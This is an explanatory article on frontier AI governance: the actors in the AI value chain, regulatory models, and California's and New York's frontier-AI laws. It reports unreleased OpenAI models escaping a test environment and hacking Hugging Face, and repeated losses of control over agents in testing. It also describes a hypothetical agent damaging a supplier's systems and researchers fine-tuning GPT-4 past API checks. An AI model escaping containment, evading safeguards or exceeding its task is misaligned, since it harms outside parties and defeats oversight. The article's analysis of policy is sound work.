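# Two-party and multi-actor models of frontier AI governance

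## The actors between a frontier model and the people it affects

Frontier AI governance covers the laws, institutions and private arrangements through which governments and others oversee frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable at a given time. Examples include the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Many of a frontier model's effects come about through companies other than the one that trained it. These companies rent out the computers it runs on, adapt it, build it into products and use those products. The people it helps or harms may never have dealt with any of them.

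A regulator that wants to influence a frontier model's effects on people must decide whom to deal with. The simplest account has two parties, a regulator and the company it regulates. How well this account fits frontier AI depends on which other actors stand between the model and the people it affects, what they can do, and what they know.

The sequence of building, hosting, modifying and using a model is usually called the value chain. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 major model providers and searched news reports, press releases and company blogs from November 2022 onwards for dealings between organisations. They found about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after dropping names that appeared fewer than three times. The dealings between them look more like a network than a chain. For instance, OpenAI distributes its models through Google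 Cloud, although Google trains rival models. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has accessed OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft.

One company can also play several roles. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a guide for American lawmakers, points out that Google rents out computing power, supplies data through YouTube, develops models and sells applications built on them. It advises lawmakers to regulate by role rather than by company.

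### Six roles, from developer to outsider

The upstream developer, which EU law calls the provider of a general-purpose AI model, trains the original model. It chooses the training data and the safeguards, decides whether and in what form to release the model, and knows more than anyone else about how training and testing went. It knows much less about how the model is eventually used. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) contrast general-purpose models with older systems that did a single job, such as screening tenants. The developer and customer of those older systems often worked together and both knew the purpose, whereas the eventual uses of a general-purpose model are hard and sometimes impossible to foresee. Upstream developers are few. Cen and colleagues began with 36, and their list extends well beyond developers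 of frontier models.

The cloud host rents out the computing power on which developers train models and customers run them. Its main means of control is cutting off a customer's access. Curl and Rozenshtein compare this to a bank freezing an account because it takes effect at once, whereas an export ban on chips takes time to work. Since the host bills by use, it also keeps precise records of processor hours and energy. It cannot tell from these records what a computation was for, though, and closer monitoring could expose customers' trade secrets.

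Three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, run the infrastructure that most AI developers use. Cen and colleagues give a rougher but broader measure of concentration. They calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman index by squaring each company's share of reported deals and adding up the results. The reciprocal of the index is the number of companies with equal shares that would produce the same concentration. It was about 18 for the 740 companies in chips and computing, and about 28 for the 1,204 companies in models. These figures measure market power only loosely, because they count publicly reported deals found in a search that began with model providers. The researchers think weighting by revenue would probably show more concentration.

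A downstream developer modifies a model that another company trained. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) counts as modification both fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller body of data, and changes outside the model, such as adding software that lets it act as an agent. The downstream developer controls its own modification, which may improve the model's abilities or weaken its safeguards, and knows what the modification is for, but often lacks information about the original model. Williams and colleagues estimate that there are thousands of such developers and that the number is growing fast. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 that November, though presumably many of them used the models without modifying them.

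A deployer, such as a bank, school or hospital, uses an AI system in its own activities, with or without modifying it. (Curl and Rozenshtein instead use the word for the company that turns a model into a product.) The deployer decides which tasks the system performs, which accounts and data it can reach and whether staff check the results. It is also close enough to notice when something goes wrong. But the provider can change the system's behaviour without telling the deployer, as Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues observe in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026). Good counts of deployers are scarce, but the three-year-old Azure figures suggest that one company had well over ten thousand among its customers.

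There are many millions of users. A user decides what to ask a system and what to do with the answer. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) notes that users, whether or not they pay, often can see little of what happens upstream. Some users are also deployers, such as organisations that use a system in their work. A person who uses one privately is not a deployer under the AI Act, the EU's main statute on AI.

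The last actor is the affected outsider, who experiences what an AI system does but had no part in producing it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) calls this person the recipient. Outsiders control nothing in the chain and may not know that an AI system was involved in any harm they suffer. A system can affect any number of outsiders.

Outsiders suffer much of the harm in reported AI incidents. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) examines publicly reported generative-AI incidents and finds that most of the harm fell on people, organisations or communities that were not interacting with the system, such as someone shown in a fake image without their knowledge. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), which covers AI of all kinds, finds a more even split, with members of the public going about ordinary civic life harmed in 39% of cases and users in 35%, and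 both harmed in some. The two works define their groups differently and depend on what the press chose to report, so their figures are weak evidence of how often AI harms outsiders overall, but they do make it hard to treat the user as the typical victim.

Harm can also reach an outsider without passing down the chain. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models. No downstream developer, deployer or user came between the two companies. Cen and colleagues found the incident in 35 documents from 18 publishers.

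When the chain of actors is long, nobody controls all of it, and their contributions are difficult to separate afterwards. Wang and colleagues argue that once a second company has fine-tuned a model or built it into a larger application, no one can cleanly separate the original from the addition to tell whose work produced which behaviour. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats such a system as a stack of layers in which different participants hold rights. On that view, being recorded as the owner of the finished system does not by itself make a downstream company responsible for layers it cannot control.

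### Three routes of release

How much a developer can still observe or withdraw depends on the route by which its model reaches other people.

A developer that offers a model only through its own product, such as a chatbot, keeps the model on machines it owns or rents. It can log what users type and the model's replies, and it can change the model overnight or withdraw it.

Most frontier developers also sell access over the internet. A customer's software sends requests to the model through an application programming interface (API), and the customer can build whatever it likes around the answers. The model's weights, the numerical parameters set during training, stay with the developer or with a cloud company that resells access, so whichever company hosts the model can still inspect the traffic and cut a customer off. However, that company often will not know who the end users are, what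 the customer's software does with an answer, or whether a person looks at the answer before it is used.

A developer can miss harmful use even when it checks the traffic through its API. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's API to fine-tune GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions, and got past the checks on their training data and on the model's inputs and outputs. When a cloud company sells the access, as Microsoft did to ByteDance, the developer may be further removed from the customer, because the customer's contract is with the cloud company.

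The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download a copy, modify it and run it on their own machines. The developer can take down its own page but cannot recall the copies, and it sees little of what people do with them. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reconstructs family trees from the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One IBM language model had 146 recorded descendants across five generations, many of them made by independent developers. About a third of all the models had no model card, the document that normally describes a model's purpose and limits, and the cards tended to get shorter from parent to child. Licences also changed between generations, sometimes departing from the upstream developer's terms.

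*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes only 7% of model downloads on Hugging Face to models that have been modified two or more times. Publishing a model's weights also passes knowledge to downstream developers. Williams and colleagues suggest that a downstream developer that has the weights may be better equipped to find and reduce the risks of its own changes than one that fine-tunes through an API.

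### What it means to "govern" one of these actors

Someone who says that a regulator should govern cloud companies, or start-ups, may have quite different things in mind.

Lawmakers may want to place a legal duty on the company that develops a frontier model. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, allows the state's attorney general to sue a developer for up to $1,000,000 if it fails to report safety incidents or to follow its own safety framework.

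A government may only want information from a company. A US executive order of 2023, since rescinded, required anyone with a large computing cluster to report its location and total capacity. Government AI safety institutes evaluate models but cannot impose fines, as Allmendinger and colleagues point out. However, companies tend to report what they have reason to care about. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risk disclosures that companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security holes, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. They were not necessarily concealing anything, because the law requires them to disclose risks that matter to investors. A regulator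 that relied on such filings would learn a good deal about risks to companies but very little about risks to outsiders.

Regulators may instead want the company to police somebody else. Curl and Rozenshtein describe a proposal under which cloud companies would need government approval before letting a customer start a training run large enough to produce a frontier model. This would put a legal duty on the cloud company too, so the meanings overlap. But the regulator is worried about the developer's conduct, and a cloud company could carry out its checks perfectly and still host a model that turns out to be dangerous.

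Claims about who governs AI can be descriptive or prescriptive, and the two are easily confused. "Cloud companies already decide who gets to train large models" describes how oversight works, and researchers could check it. "The law should bind cloud companies" is a prescription, which no description alone can settle. Wang and colleagues' argument shows the difference. They observe that upstream developers cannot foresee many uses of their models, and that courts generally limit liability to foreseeable harm, which is why telephone makers are not liable for crimes that people organise by phone. They still argue that upstream developers should not be exempt, because there are few of them, they keep access to the core components, and everybody downstream depends on them. Someone who accepted all of those facts but gave more weight to foreseeability could reach the opposite conclusion.

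A law need not address every actor in a long chain. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the AI Act distinguishes model providers, system providers and deployers, but gives the cloud host no role of its own. Product liability law, by contrast, makes every party in the chain of commerce liable to the injured person, according to Wang and colleagues, and leaves those parties to settle among themselves who finally pays.

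### A hospital's purchasing agent

In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a frontier model, and a cloud company hosts it. A start-up uses the model to build a purchasing agent, software that compares prices and places orders without a person approving each step. A hospital deploys the agent to restock its wards. When a supplier's ordering system rejects an order, the agent tries other ways to place it. In doing so, it corrupts the supplier's stock records and disables the ordering system for two days.

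Nobody instructed the hospital's purchasing agent to damage the supplier's database. The developer had tested the model before release, but never as a purchasing agent. The start-up wrote the agent's instructions and chose its tools, and the hospital set the budget and supplied the login. The cloud company has a record of how much computing the start-up used that night. The supplier has a log of strange requests from a customer's account, and of these actors, it had a contract only with the hospital.

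## The two-party model: a regulator and a regulated developer

The two-party model, which scholars of regulation also call the dyadic model, has one regulator and one regulated company. The regulator places a duty on the company, gathers information about whether the company performs it, and imposes a sanction if it does not. A regulator that oversees ten developers still fits the model if it deals with each one separately and gives nobody else a duty or a part in enforcement. In the case of the hospital's purchasing agent, such a regulator would regulate only the company that trained the model, and not the cloud company, the start-up or the hospital.

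The model fails if any of its parts is missing. A company can ignore a duty that carries no sanction, and a regulator without information cannot tell when to impose a sanction.

### When a company has reason to comply

Economists reduce the model to a comparison of costs. Suppose complying with a rule costs a company C, the regulator detects a violation with probability p, and the fine is F. A company that cares only about money complies when C is less than p × F.

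The EU's AI Act sets the maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. If the chance of detection is 10%, the expected fine is €60 million, and the provider complies if compliance costs less than that. If compliance costs €100 million, breaking the rule saves the provider €40 million on average.

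A regulator that doubles the chance of detection to 20% also doubles the expected fine, to €120 million, without a change in the law. Raising the fine works only up to a point. If compliance meant giving up a product worth €1 billion, the fine would have to exceed €10 billion, half of this provider's turnover, to deter a violation at a 10% chance of detection. Compliance with expensive duties therefore depends heavily on how much the regulator can find out.

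The condition is crude. It leaves out damage to a company's reputation and managers who obey the law because it is the law, so companies may comply more than it predicts. They may also comply less, because regulators seldom impose the maximum fine. And if a violation could do more damage than the company is worth, no fine afterwards could make the company bear the full cost.

### The enforcement pyramid

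Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argued in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that regulators should usually start with persuasion and keep punishment in reserve. Their enforcement pyramid ranks a regulator's responses by severity, and it is widest at the base because most cases should end there. At the base, the regulator advises and persuades. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then seeks a civil penalty, then a criminal one, then suspends the company's licence, and finally revokes it. When the company starts to cooperate, the regulator returns to milder measures.

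Persuasion works better when the company knows it could face sanctions if it doesn't comply. Intermediate sanctions make that threat believable. A regulator whose only sanction is drastic is in a weak position, because nobody expects it to close a useful business over a late report.

Behind the pyramid is a repeated game, which Ayres and Braithwaite took from the political scientist John Scholz. In each round the company either complies or evades, and the regulator is either flexible or strict. Some invented payoffs for the company show how it works:

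| | Flexible regulator | Strict regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Company complies | 3 | 0 |
| Company evades | 5 | 1 |

If the regulator and the developer interact only once, the developer does better by evading the rules and the regulator does better by being strict, whatever the other does. As a result, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

Now suppose they play again and again, and the regulator follows a policy of tit for tat: it starts out flexible and afterwards answers evasion with strictness and compliance with flexibility. A company that evades once and then returns to compliance gets 5 in one round and 0 in the next. A company that complies in both gets 3 and 3. If the company values the next round at a fraction d of the present one, steady compliance pays when 3 + 3d is greater than 5, which means that d must exceed two thirds. (Evading for good pays 5 and then 1 in every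 later round, which is worse than complying whenever d exceeds one half.)

Tit for tat requires the company to care about its future dealings with the regulator, and the regulator to see what the company did. Both conditions may be harder to meet in frontier AI. A developer that thinks the next six months will decide a race with its rivals may care little about its standing with a regulator in two years. Under tit for tat the regulator also forgives a first offence, which is sensible for a late report but a poor policy if the offence could kill thousands of people. For such risks a regulator would probably want to start higher up the enforcement pyramid, for example by requiring its approval before a model is released.

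### Proposals for frontier developers

Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* proposes something close to the pyramid. It borrows the idea of supervision from banking, where supervisors can gather non-public information without opening a formal investigation and have discretion over how to act on it. They can read internal documents, interview employees at every level, examine new products before they go on sale and require changes.

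Under Wills's proposal for AI, a legislature would prohibit certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Supervisors would first receive regular reports on safety measures and test results, and could then request more or sit in on internal meetings. At first they might only pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. They would also learn about unannounced models that a developer uses internally.

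In the deterrence condition, the information powers raise p, and discretion lets the supervisor fit the sanction to the case. A developer that volunteers information can expect lighter treatment, which gives it a reason to keep cooperating.

Wills lists several risks of giving officials discretion. Officials may act arbitrarily, companies may not know what counts as compliance, and an agency that holds developers' secrets becomes a target for hackers. In his longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he would therefore allow supervision only if no other kind of regulation could achieve the objective, the objective outweighs the risks of discretion, and supervision could achieve it. He thinks frontier AI meets these conditions. Someone who believed that a few fixed rules would be enough could accept the conditions but disagree that frontier AI meets them.

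*From Principles to Rules*, by Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), examines how specific the developer's duty should be. A principle might require that frontier systems be "safe and secure", while a rule might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities under a particular protocol. Rules are easier to enforce and make developers' obligations clearer, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, having regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers apply them, and urgently building up regulators' capacity. The duties should probably become more rule-like over time.

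They also state the assumptions behind this advice, including that regulators have limited expertise and access to information but are still better placed to assess a company's practices than to write detailed rules. These two assumptions are compatible because judging a practice can take less expertise than devising one. But "safe and secure" gives an ill-informed regulator very little to assess practices against, so the approach depends on how quickly the regulator learns.

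A regulator must also decide which companies to oversee. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should target large developers as companies, rather than particular models or uses. Its sample text covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI.

Their case against selecting by model concerns training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Soon after the veto, OpenAI released o1, which owed much of its ability to reinforcement learning and to extra computing while it worked on an answer. A smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the threshold, yet it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Training compute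 is also hard to define. A regulator would have to decide whether to count the computing that produced synthetic training data, or a training run that failed halfway. A law that referred directly to dangerous abilities instead would give developers a reason not to look for them.

Selecting by company also lets the regulator address risks that are not properties of a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples are the theft of a powerful algorithm, sabotage by an employee, and a developer quietly abolishing an internal safety check. They compare frontier AI with banking, where a failure inside the company can suddenly make a safe product dangerous, and contrast it with drugs, which seldom become riskier after they leave the factory. The banking comparison fits a model that stays on the developer's servers better than an open-weight model, which the developer cannot recall.

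A developer might try to escape regulation by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways of treating related companies as one, and that such a split would be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier.

### Whom California and New York bind

California's SB 53 classifies developers by the computing used to train their models and by their revenue. The statute, reproduced in the AGORA archive as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. This total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which addresses part of Ball and Ramakrishnan's complaint, but excludes the computing a model uses to answer questions. A *large* frontier developer is a frontier developer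 that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must notify the state of critical safety incidents and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. The civil penalty applies only to large developers, however, so a smaller one faces no fine under that part of the law if it fails to report.

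Because California measures a developer's size by revenue, a laboratory that had raised billions of dollars but sold nothing could escape the state's heavier duties even if it exceeded Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold.

New York adopted California's definitions. Its original law combined the threshold of 10²⁶ operations with a training cost of more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaces the cost test with the revenue test for large developers. It differs from California's law mainly in how the state gets information and what it can do about violations.

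| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Frontier developer | Trained, or began training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates | Same |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
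| Deadline for critical incidents | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that one occurred |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Registration | None | Large developers file a statement every two years and share the office's costs |

New York's registration duty is a little like Wills's proposal, because a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement. However, Wills would let officials sit in on meetings, which would give them far more access than a filed statement does.

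California's governor approved the state's law on 29 September 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). New York's Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027 (New York State Legislature, codified text, 2026).

California's penalty is small by the deterrence condition. At a 10% chance of detection, a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $100,000. Even if the state caught every violation, $1 million would be at most 0.2% of any large frontier developer's revenue. Legislators had considered $10 million but reduced it, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. A developer can commit several violations, so the total may be higher, but the penalty alone would not stop a company from breaking a promise in its own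 framework that is expensive to keep.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy, a purpose beyond deterrence. The law lets developers design their own risk management, because they have much of the expertise, and gives public bodies ways to check their claims. But the evidence is only as good as the developers' disclosures, which are enforced by the same small penalty.

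General law can add a much heavier sanction. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The suit relies on public nuisance and a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. No court has yet tested the allegations.

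The same month, the governor released proposals that would fill in the upper part of California's pyramid. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials could order a developer to halt a model immediately if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and the developer could then challenge the order in court. The governor's announcement, in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), also calls for the state to set baseline standards instead of leaving them to companies. Schuett and colleagues expected this movement towards rules, which came less than a year after SB 53 took effect. The proposals are not binding until the legislature acts. Federal policy may work against this movement. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*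 (2026) reports that a presidential order of December 2025 discourages state regulation of AI.

### The case for binding developers alone

Both state laws address frontier developers. One could go further and argue that regulators concerned with frontier AI should address nobody else:

1. Serious risk originates with a few companies, the frontier developers.
2. Those companies control what happens to their models afterwards.
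3. The regulator can learn from them what it needs to know.
4. Binding them costs less than binding anyone else.

Therefore the regulator should place its duties on frontier developers alone.

Wills, Schuett and colleagues, and Ball and Ramakrishnan all offer support for parts of this argument, but none of them defends its conclusion, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expressly leave room for some regulation of uses. Still, this argument is the strongest version of the two-party model as a guide to whom the law should bind. Each of its premises could be true or false independently.

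### Does serious risk start with a few companies?

Frontier models cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to develop, and Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies are developing them. Some of the risks they worry about, such as a model that learns to deceive its developer, would arise during training, before any customer was involved. A customer such as a hospital would probably not notice such a tendency and could do little about it.

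The attack on Hugging Face is good evidence for this premise, since it began inside OpenAI's own testing. It may not have been an isolated case. The California attorney general's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

Much depends on which harms count as serious, though. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also help with certain weapons, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. This definition naturally puts the focus on frontier developers. If fake images or the supplier's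 two lost days in the hospital case also count, much of the harm starts with the people who adapt and use models.

Even catastrophic risk may not stay confined to a few companies. As methods improve and computing gets cheaper, a developer well behind the frontier can reach abilities that only the leaders had a few years earlier. The California legislature found in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need more legislation.

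Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that dangerous abilities might spread, for example to anyone who wanted to design a biological weapon, and that regulating large developers might then be inadequate. They reply that it would still be necessary because the most advanced systems would pose their own risks. That seems right, but it supports binding developers along with others, and the case for binding only developers holds only while no one else has the dangerous abilities.

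### Can the regulator learn enough from developers?

A regulator has good reason to begin with developers, since they know the most about training and testing. But getting that information from them and understanding it is difficult.

Reporting duties cover only the incidents the law defines. Under SB 53, a loss of control is a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model also counts if the model uses it to subvert the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A regulator would plainly want to know about the attack on Hugging Face, but the definition does not obviously cover it. The governor's panel has since recommended that developers report more kinds of incident and report critical ones within 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch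 to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

Requests for information after an incident have also led to disputes. California's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September 2026 (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that the state now accuses the company of stonewalling. The complaint describes OpenAI's answers as "just a smattering" of public information, along with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and has published detailed technical and independent reports.

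Whoever is right, the dispute is a stronger argument against relying on subpoenas than against supervision. Wills wants supervisors to have access before anything goes wrong, when a company has less to lose by being open. An official who already knew how OpenAI isolated its test systems would not have had to start with a subpoena.

Supervision would not help with facts that the developer doesn't have. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. If it missed them, a supervisor reading its internal reports might have missed them too. This problem is greater after release. In the hospital case, a regulator with full access to the developer's records would learn how the model performed in tests, but not which login the hospital supplied or what happened to the supplier's database.

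Officials also need the expertise to judge what they see, but AI companies can pay experts far more than governments can. Wills thinks some experts will accept lower pay for the chance to serve the public and make decisions with real authority. Since contributing to *Trust but Verify*, one person has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53. These moves show how small the pool of experts is, though not that anyone's judgement was biased.

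Regulatory capture is the tendency of a regulator to serve the industry it oversees. Wills is mainly concerned with a weak form, in which supervisors become too deferential, perhaps because they depend on the industry's expertise or hope to work there. A government can also depend on the industry's money. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion of industry-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that this helped to turn a budget deficit into a surplus. The state's attorney general still sued OpenAI, so dependence does not always lead to leniency. However, a supervisor's position differs from an attorney general's because a supervisor works with the company's staff every week.

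Regulatory capture is a particular problem for the two-party model because the repeated game needs a regulator and a company that deal with each other often and come to trust each other, which also makes capture more likely. A narrow mandate and careful hiring, which Wills recommends, would help. So would New York's practice of charging all large developers for the office's costs, since the funding then doesn't depend on any one company's goodwill. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed a more radical solution, giving public-interest groups a place in the relationship, but that gives up the two-party model.

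The premise is plausible for information about training, testing and internal use if the regulator has standing access and competent staff. It is much less plausible for information about what happens after release.

### Is it cheaper to bind developers?

The two-party model may cost less because it regulates few organisations. There are perhaps ten frontier developers, thousands of downstream developers and many more deployers. If ten developers each spent a hypothetical $20 million a year on compliance, the total would be $200 million. That is about $11,000 for each of the 18,000 organisations that used Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service in late 2023. A rule for those organisations would cost more in total if each needed even a few weeks of a lawyer's time.

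Ball and Ramakrishnan illustrate the danger with HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and all business users except small ones to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that could materially affect a consumer's access to jobs or to services such as banking and healthcare. The bill defined a decision so broadly that an employer might have had to assess a social media platform's algorithm before advertising a job there, because the algorithm affects who sees the ad. Ball and Ramakrishnan also fear that such laws would push decisions about AI up to senior managers and discourage the small experiments through which companies find out what a new technology is good for.

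Ball and Ramakrishnan say that legislators proposed the same framework in at least a dozen states, so the example is not an isolated case, but it covers only one broad definition. A law limited to final decisions on loans or insurance claims would affect far fewer people, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that impact assessments might be reasonable there.

The cost of binding developers also varies with the duty. Publishing a safety framework is cheap for a company with $500 million in revenue. At the other extreme, Ball and Ramakrishnan mention oversight like that of nuclear power plants, with operating licences, continuous inspections and security clearances. Duties like those could also affect everyone who builds on the developers' models, by delaying new models and raising prices.

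Total cost is also the wrong comparison if the two rules prevent different harms. A developer's safety framework might do nothing to stop a hospital from giving a purchasing agent too much freedom, but the hospital could set a spending limit in an afternoon, and that might help a lot. The premise is most convincing for risks that arise in training, because the developer can address them once for every later user.

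### What developers control afterwards

The remaining premise is that developers control what happens to their models after release. Whether they do depends on how the model is released, and may also depend on whether another company has modified it, a cloud company hosts it, or it acts for a deployer without a person approving each step. The RAISE Act leaves the question open because, although it binds only developers, a large developer facing a claim may still argue that another person or company was responsible for the harm.

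## Third parties as intermediaries: auditors, gatekeepers and public-interest groups

A regulator that lacks the staff or access to check on a developer can have a third party do it. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The two-party model leaves out these auditors because it includes only the regulator and the regulated company.

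*Theorizing regulatory intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) presents a model of regulation with a regulator (R), an intermediary (I) and a target (T), which scholars call the RIT model. The regulator makes the rules, and the target is the company or person whose behaviour the regulator wants to change. The intermediary is anyone who works with the regulator, directly or indirectly, to bring about that change. It may be a firm that sells audits, a charity that certifies fair-trade goods or a separate government agency.

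Intermediaries can contribute expertise that a regulator lacks. A firm that tests models for a living may know ways around a model's safeguards that no official knows. An intermediary can also explain to a developer what a vague duty means in practice, then check whether the developer performs it. It can give customers and the public a reason to believe the developer's claims, and it can give the regulator feedback on the rules. An auditor that visits five developers may notice that all five misread the same rule, which a regulator reading five written reports could easily miss.

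*Enriching the RIT framework* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) extends the model to chains and networks of intermediaries and to relationships that change over time. In a chain, a state agency might certify a testing company, which might hire a specialist laboratory to find out whether an AI model helps with biological weapons. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a network, in which three countries each license a different selection from seven private regulators of facial recognition. A company that hired a regulator licensed in all three countries could sell its product in all of them.

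Intermediaries also bring problems, which Abbott and colleagues trace to the intermediaries' character, goals and origins. They stress the importance of how intermediaries are selected and who selects them. The main danger is regulatory capture, which can take more forms when there are three parties. A developer can capture the auditor or capture the regulator directly. An auditor with more expertise than the regulator may also steer the regulator, for instance towards rules that require a lot of auditing. Abbott and colleagues think good design can reduce these problems, but a government that brings in an auditor because it lacks expertise may also lack the expertise to notice that the auditor has become too lenient.

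### When gatekeepers work

Some intermediaries can do more than watch and report. A gatekeeper can prevent misconduct by refusing a service that the wrongdoer needs, as a lawyer does by declining to sign off on a dishonest share offering. Reinier Kraakman, a legal scholar, asked in *Gatekeepers* (1986) when the law should hold such people liable for failing to refuse. He gave four conditions:

1. Practicable penalties on the wrongdoers themselves cannot deter serious misconduct.
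2. Gatekeepers do not have enough private reason to refuse on their own.
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
4. Legal rules can get gatekeepers to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.

The registration scheme proposed in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) is a useful test case for these conditions. Developers would have to register their most advanced models with the government, in confidence, and disclose how they trained and tested them. Commercial buyers would face penalties for failing to check that a model was registered, just as employers do for failing to check that a new employee may legally work. If the government discovered a serious risk, it could suspend the registration, and buyers would have to stop using the model.

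Three of Kraakman's conditions look fairly easy to meet here. No fine could cover the worst damage that a frontier model might do, a hospital has little reason of its own to care whether a model is on a government register, and looking up an entry costs almost nothing. (Asking every hospital to test the model would be another matter.)

The reliability condition is harder to meet. A developer that could not sell to American companies might sell abroad or use the model only inside its own business. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had not been released, so no buyer could have refused them. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads an open-weight model for internal use should have to check the register. If it did not have to, a developer could avoid this check by publishing its weights.

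An auditor is a gatekeeper only if the developer needs the auditor's approval for something. An auditor that can merely publish a critical report is a monitor, and its influence depends on how the regulator, customers and investors respond to the report.

### A seat for public-interest groups

Auditors watch the company, but Ayres and Braithwaite, who proposed the enforcement pyramid, wanted somebody to watch the regulator as well. Their remedy for regulatory capture, tripartism, gives a public-interest group access to all the information the regulator has, a seat in negotiations between the regulator and the company, and the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute the company.

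The right to sue arguably matters most, because information and a place in negotiations are of limited use to a group that everyone can ignore. If a captured regulator quietly drops a case, the group can bring it, so a developer would have to win over both. Because the developer might try to do that, Ayres and Braithwaite wanted the group's position to be contestable, so that a rival could replace a group that had become too friendly with the developer.

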